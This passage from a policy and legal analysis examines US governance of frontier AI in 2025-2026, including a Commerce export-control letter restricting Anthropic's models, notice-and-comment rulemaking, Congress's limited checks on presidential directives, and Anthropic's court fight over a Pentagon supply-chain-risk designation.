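
| Measure | Exemption | Public comment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule on reporting by AI developers, September 2024 | Defense Production Act, with its own comment rule | 30 days, before the rule could bind anyone | Never became final |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Export control law | 120 days, after publication | Commerce announced its withdrawal before most duties began |
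| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Export control law | None | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

The reporting rule came closest to following the ordinary notice-and-comment process. Commerce proposed that companies report every quarter on plans to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a set size. It published the thresholds and the questions and allowed the minimum 30 days for comment. President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule.

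Commerce had started collecting reports in early 2024 without the rule, by sending demands directly to the companies. Section 4559 applies to regulations, not to individual requests for information.

The AI diffusion rule was far larger. Commerce published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to most of the world, with generous exceptions for 18 allies and caps for many other countries. Commerce also put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time. It issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took legal effect at once and the agency took comments afterwards. Most duties were to begin on 15 May, the last day for comments. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule, which ran to more than 200 pages, "in secret".

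On 13 May, with two days left for comments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In a statement quoted by Just Security, Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Companies that disliked the rule got what they wanted without Commerce having to weigh the comments and answer them. Under the APA an agency usually has to repeal a rule by the procedure it used to make it, so the export control exemption that let one administration adopt a sweeping policy in its final week also let the next abandon it with a press release.

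The letter to Anthropic went further than either rule. It applied to one developer and Commerce did not publish it, whereas the diffusion rule had covered any developer whose model passed a published threshold. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

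Even without an exemption, Commerce might not have had to tell the public. Section 553 lets an agency serve notice on the people a rule names instead of publishing the notice in the Federal Register. But Anthropic could then have replied before the order took effect and warned that it would have to cut off Americans too. Commerce might have gone ahead anyway, or it might have given the company a few days to find a way to sort users by nationality.

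Anthropic's customers also had information that Commerce needed. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their sales systems and coding tools might be sending requests to Fable automatically, sometimes on behalf of foreign employees who never opened the model. A business in that position could not easily tell whether it was complying. Officials can learn about such problems quickly by asking, though a government facing an urgent threat may reasonably decide not to.

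### What a company can still take to court

The export control exemption removes the usual way of suing Commerce, but two kinds of claim survive. The first is that the government violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about an employee dismissed by the CIA, the Supreme Court held that Congress must say so very clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims from court. Section 4821 mentions only the APA. In *Franklin*, the Court also said it could review the president's acts for constitutionality. Judge Lin's ruling that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism shows that such claims can succeed with good evidence of motive.

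Without evidence of retaliation, a developer would probably turn to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The nearest precedent is that of Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence in the 1990s to publish encryption software he had written. A district court ruled for him, holding that software can be speech, but the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the Amendment probably protects what people write with a language model, but not the model's weights. If that is right, Fable's customers might have had a better claim than Anthropic, since they lost a tool for producing text.

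When a government requires a licence for speech, courts ask for safeguards, which Mark and Scher list as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Commerce had published no standards for Fable's return and set itself no deadline, but a court might not insist on either. Courts have usually upheld controls on software because the controls dealt with what the code does and not with what it expresses, and the safeguards matter much less for such restrictions. Judges also defer more to the government on national security. Mark and Scher expect a well-designed approval system to survive a court challenge, but they mean one that Congress has authorised.

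A company can also bring an *ultra vires* claim, which argues that Commerce went beyond its statutory power, but this is much harder to win than an ordinary suit under the APA. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington decided two such cases about export controls. FedEx objected that Commerce held carriers liable for illegal shipments they did not know about. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, objected when Commerce restricted its purchases over alleged forced labour. The court ruled for Commerce both times because a company had to show an obvious and extreme error, not just that the department had probably misread the law. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a desperate long pass in American football, which rarely succeeds.

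This standard matters for the dispute over whether access to Fable was an export. Anthropic had good arguments that it was not, including the export control bureau's own earlier advice. In an ordinary case they might well have been enough, since in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. But the Court based that ruling on the APA's sections on review, which do not apply under the export control law. Commerce may therefore need only an arguable reading of the statute, and its reading was arguable, though doubtful.

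Courts also have difficulty ruling in time. Commerce withdrew the restriction on Fable a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so no judge had to decide whether it had been lawful. An official who expects to lose can usually withdraw an informal order before a ruling, and can issue another one later.

### How often agencies skip the proposal

Agencies outside AI policy often use exemptions. In a December 2012 report (GAO-13-21), the GAO used a sample of final rules from 2003 to 2010 to estimate how often agencies had published no proposal. The estimates were about 35 per cent for major rules, most of which affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, and about 44 per cent for other rules. Agencies usually cited good cause, which they gave as a reason for 77 per cent of the major rules without a proposal and 61 per cent of the non-major rules without one.

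Some of these omissions deprived the public of very little, since Congress may have dictated what a rule must contain or set a deadline that left no time for comment. Agencies invited comments after the fact on 77 of the 123 major rules in the sample that they had issued without a proposal, but for 26 of those 77 they had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. The GAO thought this a missed opportunity, because agencies that did respond had often improved their rules.

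If more than a third of major rules skip the proposal, an AI directive departs less from what agencies do in practice than from the procedure in section 553. But even a rule issued without a proposal normally appears in the Federal Register with a legal basis, and a company can normally challenge it in court. The letter to Anthropic was not published in this way, and the export control law removes most of a company's ability to challenge such a directive in court.

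### Whether comments change rules

The best-known evidence that comments matter also suggests that they matter mainly when businesses write them. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but the Yackees found no similar effect for other groups.

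In *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch*, published the same year, Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules and found that comments from interest groups often change a rule's content. Most of the rules in this research attracted little public attention, and one would expect well-informed companies to have the most influence over such rules. The research also cannot show why officials changed a rule. An agency may have been planning to soften it anyway, or businesses may have sent better evidence.

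A 1998 study by Marissa Golden, however, compared 11 rules from three agencies and found that the agencies did not consistently favour business, although businesses wrote most of the comments on some of the rules. The agencies seldom made large changes, and they were more willing to change a rule when commenters agreed with one another.

Notice and comment is more open than a procedure to which officials invite only businesses, even when businesses dominate it. It also leaves a record that lets researchers such as the Yackees detect bias toward business, whereas nobody could repeat their study on the voluntary framework. A critic could conclude that notice and comment would mostly give AI developers another way to lobby, but they already have better ways, such as commenting privately on a draft of the framework.

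An earlier export rule on hacking tools, a subject close to frontier AI, shows what public comments can add. In May 2015 Commerce proposed to control "intrusion software", meaning programs that break into computers. The export control law then in force did not require Commerce to take comments, but it accepted them for two months and received almost 300. Security researchers and companies explained that the rule would cover the tools they used to find and repair flaws, and that they would need licences to warn foreign colleagues about an attack in progress. Commerce did not adopt the rule. The government then negotiated exceptions for this work with the other countries in the arms control arrangement behind the proposal, and issued a narrower rule in October 2021.

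The 2015 case closely parallels Fable. In both, officials worried about software that finds weaknesses in other software, and people who use such software for defence had reason to think that a broad restriction would leave systems less safe. In 2015 they could say so before the restriction applied. But the new rule took more than six years, and a rule on a particular AI model would be useless after such a long delay.

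### The time a rule takes

Mark and Scher say the mismatch between agencies' timetables and the pace of AI progress is one of the main obstacles to regulating model releases. For example, Commerce proposed the reporting rule on 11 September 2024. If it had taken the median 401 days reported by the Cato Institute, the rule would have become final in mid-October 2025, almost nine months after President Trump cancelled the order it was based on.

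The law requires only a small part of those 401 days. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period and requires a 30-day wait before a final rule takes effect. The Defense Production Act sets a minimum comment period of 30 days. Agencies spend most of the remaining time reading comments, drafting responses that can withstand a court challenge and getting White House approval. A rule that draws extensive comments from companies will take longer, but officials who treated it as urgent could finish in well under the median time.

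The restriction on Fable lasted 18 days, which was too short for a comment period. If the danger was as serious as Lutnick believed, he was right not to wait for one, and a short statement of reasons afterwards was the most anyone could have expected. Officials did have time to take comments on the voluntary framework, which they were still using in the autumn. They could have published its procedures when they finished it at the end of July, taken comments for 30 days while the reviews went ahead, and had three months to answer them before December.

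## Why Congress has a weak hold on directives

Congress could have required officials to publish the voluntary framework and take comments on it, but only by statute, and President Trump could have vetoed the bill. A president can issue a directive alone, but Congress can seldom undo one without either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

### The first-mover advantage

Presidents have what political scientists call a first-mover advantage over Congress. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, attribute it to who has to pass a bill. A president who wants a new law must get it through committees and both chambers, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. If the president issues a directive instead, the policy changes first, and opponents must then pass a bill to reverse it, which the president needs to stop only once.

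Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly the government oversees frontier AI, from no oversight to strict licensing. Current law is at 30 and the president wants 70. Each of the 100 senators has a preferred point and votes for whichever option is closer to it. In order from laxest to strictest, the 41st senator wants 40, the senators in the middle want 50, and the 67th wants 60.

1. The president first considers a statute. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill needs the 41st senator and everyone stricter. That senator wants 40, which is 10 points above current law, and will not accept anything more than 10 points above 40. A statute can therefore reach 50 at most.
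2. The president issues a directive at 60 instead. If Congress passes a bill to lower it, the president vetoes the bill, and Congress needs 67 votes to override. The 67th senator already has exactly the preferred policy and votes no. At most 66 senators want a lower point, so the directive survives.
3. A directive at 70 would fail. The 67th senator would then be 10 points from the policy and would prefer a bill at 51, as would the 66 laxer senators. Congress could override the veto, and the president would end up with little more than a statute would have given.

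The president's best choice is a directive at 60, 10 points stricter than any statute that could pass. A more divided Senate widens the gap. If the 41st senator wanted 35, a statute could reach only 40, but the president could still set the directive at 60. Moe and Howell's own version has no filibuster, so a simple majority would pass a statute at 50, and the result in this example is the same.

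Most of these senators would still rather keep the directive, at 60, than return to the old law, at 30, because those in the middle prefer 50, which is closer to 60. But they lose the chance to choose 50. The directive therefore clearly weakens democratic legitimacy if Congress could have passed a statute at 50, and weakens it much less if Congress would have left the law at 30.

The example simplifies Congress to one chamber, although a bill to undo a directive must also pass the House. It puts AI policy on a single line, although members who agree about testing models may disagree about whether federal law should override state law. It also assumes that the president may lawfully choose any policy on that line. Presidents sometimes lack that authority, as the Supreme Court ruled in the steel and tariff cases.

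Moe and Howell think such models make Congress look stronger than it is, because they leave out the work of building a coalition among hundreds of members. Their article offers a theory but does not test it, though they cite a count in which Congress overrode only about 7 per cent of vetoes. They also doubt that members will defend Congress's powers for their own sake, because a senator judges a directive by what it does for voters at home and any one member gains little from protecting the institution. The law professor Neal Devins makes a similar argument but describes an exception, when Vietnam and Watergate pushed members to act together to check the president.

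Presidents issue some directives to carry out what Congress intended, as *The Dual Executive* points out. Part of Biden's 2023 order did this by calling for guidance on how agencies use AI, since Congress had already asked for such guidance in 2020. The first-mover model applies to the parts of a directive that Congress would not have chosen.

### Money

Congress can refuse to pay for a policy it dislikes. Two days after taking office in 2009, President Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention camp within a year. Congress used large defence bills to ban spending on moving detainees to the United States. Obama vetoed one of these bills in October 2015, partly because of the Guantánamo restrictions, but then signed a revised version that kept the ban, and the camp was still open when he left office.

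The same method could work for AI. Government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Congress could use a spending bill to bar Commerce from restricting a model unless it publishes its reasons. The president could veto that bill too, but that would risk a government shutdown.

A funding ban has less effect on a measure that costs almost nothing. Commerce took Fable off the market with one letter, and under the September accord the companies hire their own auditors. Members would also struggle to draft a ban on parts of a framework they have not read. Control over funding gives Congress more influence when it wants to build something. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models.

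### Hearings, subpoenas and confirmations

The majority party decides whom a committee questions. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its Republican chairman to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to a hearing on AI policy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Lutnick is due before the committee on 17 December, but his appearance comes during an inquiry into whether Nvidia's chips were diverted to China.

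Hearings can still bring out useful facts. Without Representative Bera's question in July to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, the public might not know that Kessler saw those controls as a way to deal with developers who skipped the voluntary review.

A committee can subpoena documents or testimony, but it has trouble enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute an official who refuses, and a civil suit can outlast the president's term. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

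Companies are easier for Congress to investigate because they cannot claim executive privilege. AI developers probably have copies of the emails in which officials named the trusted partners they had cleared. The government refused to release those emails in October, but a committee could ask the developers for them without involving the White House.

Committees also have a stronger claim than the public to the government's own copies, because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not authorize officials to withhold records from Congress. But the executive branch takes "Congress" to mean a whole house or a committee, normally acting through its chair. A minority member who asks alone has few more rights than any other requester.

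The Senate can also use its power to confirm or reject nominees. Lutnick, Kessler and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, all needed its approval, and a senator can delay a nominee until an agency answers questions. The Senate has less power over officials once they are in the job, because it can remove them only after the House impeaches them. White House advisers such as David Sacks don't need confirmation, and presidents can leave an agency without a confirmed head. The Brennan Center noted in June that the cybersecurity agency CISA had been without one since Trump took office.

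### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The Act applies only to agencies' rules, so it does not cover executive orders. It also excludes rules of "particular applicability", which almost certainly include a letter restricting one company's models.

Congress could probably have used the Act against the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which covered a whole industry. The export control law exempts Commerce from several named procedures but does not mention those in the Act.

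The voluntary framework is harder to classify. The GAO has treated some agency guidance as rules under the Act, including guidance on car loans that Congress then cancelled in 2018. Members could ask the GAO for an opinion on the framework, but they would need its text.

Even where the Act applies, the president can veto a resolution cancelling a rule. Congress has therefore used the Act almost entirely against rules made under a previous president, which the new president also wanted cancelled. It offers little help against the policies of a sitting president.

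### Ending an emergency

Congress could once take back emergency powers more easily. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the two houses could end an emergency with a resolution that never went to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in immigration law, which had let one house reverse the attorney general's decision not to deport someone. The Court held that Congress must send such measures to the president like any other legislation. Two years later, Congress amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

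Before *Chadha*, majorities in both houses could end an emergency. Now a president can veto their resolution and keep the emergency going with the support of just over a third of one house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short.

None of this would have helped Anthropic, because Commerce can use the export control law without a declared emergency.

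### What Congress has passed

Congress has passed narrower laws on AI. In January 2021 it created a national programme for AI research as part of a defence law. In 2025 it made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Neither law requires developers to do anything before releasing a frontier model.

Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The broadest proposal, the Great American AI Act, began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required large developers to publish how they manage risks and blocked state laws on developing models for three years. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*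 (2026), the House Democrats' AI commission would not support the draft in that form, while the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, worried that it did too little to protect innovation and wanted federal law to displace more state rules.

In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not published it by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

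### Letters about the framework

Some members of Congress who could not pass a bill wrote letters instead. Fortune (2026) reported that on 4 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to six senior officials about what they called the administration's "unpredictable approach". They cited the restriction on Anthropic's models. They also argued, as quoted by CyberScoop, that officials who use a power delegated by Congress, such as export control, must keep Congress "fully apprised" of what they do.

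The senators also warned that customers might stop relying on American companies' models if the government could cut off access without explanation. They said a Chinese AI laboratory's share price had nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls. In their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days and said that a sound process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework".

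The framework was still secret when the 30 days ran out. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to ask how much the industry had influenced it. Republicans have written too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, urged the White House task force to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety. Officials face no penalty if they don't answer such letters.

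### The objection of 29 September

On the day the AI companies signed the accord at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

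Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure in which the Senate passes a bill without a roll call unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

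Cruz gave reasons that go beyond loyalty to Trump. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said the bill would give the board and Commerce too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors. That warning has some merit because the bill did not yet have a number, but it applies at least as well to the unpublished voluntary framework.

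The episode is weak evidence of how many senators supported the bill, because nobody voted. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing, but that agreement does not mean 60 senators would vote for a particular text.

### The bills pending in December

Members of Congress had made stronger proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

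| Proposal | Sponsors | Distinctive provision | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, a Democrat | No binding federal safety standards | Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff, a Democrat | Approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

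None of these bills would override stronger state laws, as the June draft would have done for three years. That should help win over Democrats but make it harder to persuade Republicans such as Cruz. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, which is a weakness when the technology is moving fast.

All three bills are also short of time. None had become law by early December, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so their sponsors would have to start again in the next one. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through a bill of their own.

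### What the November elections change

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the party will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and cites an NBC News estimate that it will have 259 of the 435 House seats.

After the elections, Democrats will chair the committees, so members who had to write letters in 2026 will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas in 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of export decisions on advanced chips and of how developers test their models before release. It also advises companies to consider voluntary commitments carefully before making them, and to check that they are consistent with what the companies tell Congress. A committee may therefore hold a public hearing on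 a promise that a company made privately to Commerce.

The elections do much less to change who can make law. If every member votes, Democrats need four Senate Republicans to end a filibuster, and 11 Senate and 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert (2026), in *Democrats win US Senate, ending Republican dominance*, report that Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda.

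The worked example described a president who wants more oversight than Congress does, as Biden probably did in 2023. From January, the president will mostly be the one who wants less, since many Democrats want binding rules and Trump opposes them. The veto also protects him in this case, because he can block a stricter statute with the support of just 34 of the 100 senators. Meanwhile, his officials can keep imposing the restrictions they choose through directives and letters.

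A veto override is possible. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Newsweek that coalitions of the necessary size no longer looked inconceivable. AI also divides Republicans. In September Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-regulate". Hawley's support matters more to Democrats now, but they would still need ten other Republican senators to override a veto.

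### Do directives give Congress an excuse?

Some critics think presidential action makes a statute less likely. The consumer advocate MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, argues that Biden's order used up time and political capital that could have gone into legislation, and gave Congress "cover to do nothing but write bland reports". Moe and Howell note that legislators sometimes prefer to "shift the responsibility" for a divisive decision to the executive. Legislators may have this motive on frontier AI, because any vote on it is likely to anger either the industry or voters who fear the technology.

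Republican leaders gave the claim some support in September 2026. After the White House meeting with AI companies, Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles but did not commit to legislation. Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A member of Congress who did not want to vote on AI could cite either the industry's principles or the president's existing powers as a reason to wait.

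The timing fits less well with MacCleery's argument that directives give Congress an excuse not to legislate. For more than sixteen months, between the end of Biden's order in January 2025 and Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, no presidential directive set up reviews of new frontier models, yet Congress still passed no general statute. Removing the supposed excuse was therefore not enough. This does not refute MacCleery, because Trump opposed regulation during those months and could have vetoed a bill.

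Weak support for regulation may explain both the directive and the missing statute. *Persistent unilateral action* argues that interest groups too weak to get a law through Congress may receive a directive as a consolation, and may later be unable to defend it against a hostile president. Strong groups get statutes and can protect them. On this view, advocates of AI oversight in 2023 would have failed to get a statute even if Biden had not signed an order.

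Other members treated the directives as a reason to legislate. Obernolte and Trahan published their 296-page draft on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. The order cannot have caused a draft of that length in two days, and people in Washington had been expecting it for months, but in an accompanying article they argued that the order was insufficient and that lasting rules required Congress. The free-market Pelican Institute's *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argued that no executive mandate could take over Congress's responsibility.

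The evidence is better for the months that followed. Warner and Schiff, two of the five senators who complained in August about the restriction on Anthropic, had proposed their own bills by December. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Hawley said in September that he was glad officials were doing some testing informally, but he wanted to "put a little more process around it". These senators treated the directives as a model to improve on. They were also reacting to an approaching election, warnings from the AI industry and reports of models hacking into computer systems, so the directives were at most one cause among several.

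A president can also speed up legislation by threatening to act alone. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) describes how Franklin Roosevelt did this in 1942, when he wanted to control farm prices but Congress had left farm products out of the price control law. He threatened to impose the controls himself, and Congress gave him the power. Members had a reason to act because the policy was coming either way, and a statute let them help shape it. Trump has made no such threat about AI. He opposes new restrictions on AI companies, so when Congress does nothing, he keeps both his freedom to act and the light regulation he prefers.

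## Personal control and unequal treatment of companies

As long as Congress does not legislate on frontier AI, federal policy depends largely on what President Trump wants, and he can change his mind quickly. Policy is personalized when outcomes depend on the president's preferences, his relationships and who has access to him rather than on published criteria. A company then has to predict how the government will treat its next model by studying the president and the people around him.

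### Political direction and personalization

Presidents are expected to have policy preferences. People who vote for a candidate promising lighter regulation want agencies to regulate less, and they would have good reason to complain if officials carried on as before. Political direction of this kind applies to every company in the same position. A rough test for personalization is whether the government would have treated a company differently if it had made the same model but been on better terms with the White House.

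On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This was a fairly clear example of ordinary direction because, wise or not, it was a written policy that applied to all suppliers. The government's later treatment of a supplier that refused the term is harder to classify.

A president may also drop a general policy because one acquaintance called and another did not. The result then depends on access, but swapping the names would not reveal this because no company is singled out.

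### The cancelled signing

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

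Trump told reporters that he had "postponed" the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. One official blamed David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser earlier in the year. The official said Sacks had phoned the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could harden into licensing and slow American developers down. Another source said that Trump simply hates regulation and thought only "doomers" wanted the order.

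These explanations are compatible, since a president who already disliked regulation may have needed only a reminder. Nobody outside the White House knows what Trump would have done without the call, and the account of it comes from unnamed people, at least one of whom was evidently annoyed with Sacks.

The order itself was mild. In a leaked draft, most of the text dealt with the government's own defences, and the review of models was already voluntary. The main burden on companies was a 90-day window for government access before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, so officials might have had several reviews running at once. Drafting seems to have resumed quickly, because the government later refused to release a draft dated 24 May. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the window to 30 days.

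Officials who supported the order, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, apparently had no chance to answer Sacks before Trump decided, even though the White House had briefed companies on its plans in late April, leaving weeks for open debate. A defender could say that the president heard an objection and got a better order twelve days later. That may be right, although no one has shown that Sacks's call led to the shorter window, which several companies wanted anyway.

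Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that AI policy depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The June order is some evidence against that conclusion, because Trump signed it despite the objections. He also did not make testing of advanced models mandatory, although Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged him to do so days before the planned ceremony. Access to the president can evidently affect when he makes a decision, and perhaps its details, without determining the result.

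Access to other officials also mattered. In mid-June Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described companies "navigating personalities" because there were no clear rules. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's model to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had helped reopen contact with Anthropic in the spring because she took seriously Bessent's warnings about what Mythos could do to banks. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, disagreed over how far the Treasury should be involved. Every White House has such rivalries, but they affect companies more when no published procedure specifies which official decides.

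### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms always barred the Pentagon from using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

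In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. Hegseth answered that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

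The next afternoon Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using products from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on defence contractors doing business with Anthropic. The company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted it.

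The Pentagon based the formal designation on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | A 2010 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
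| Why the Pentagon acted, in the judges' view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Designation stays in place |

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the officials' statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and attitude, and a Pentagon memorandum attributed the rising risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

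In Washington, two of three judges read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, so it could deny the military some functions even with good intentions. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential.

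Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive acts such as sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar point about technology companies. CCIA is a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. Many software companies limit how customers may use their products, and if openly enforcing those limits can count as a security risk, officials can designate many of them.

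The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the judges disagree about motive, partly because they were reviewing different measures. Katsas had to explain why the Pentagon would exclude Claude from its supply chain, and a dispute over contract terms explains that well. Lin also had to consider the wider measures, which the dispute explains poorly, because the fear that Claude might fail during a military operation is no reason for the housing finance regulator to stop using it.

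On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic has won a ruling that the government punished it for its speech, but it still cannot sell Claude to the Pentagon.

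### Was the June letter retaliation?

On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Nine days later, the Commerce Department sent the export control letter that took Fable and Mythos off the market. Anyone who had followed the Pentagon dispute had grounds to suspect that the letter was a second punishment.

There is good evidence that officials were responding to a security problem:

- Reports of the letter mention Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence and no complaint about Anthropic's views.
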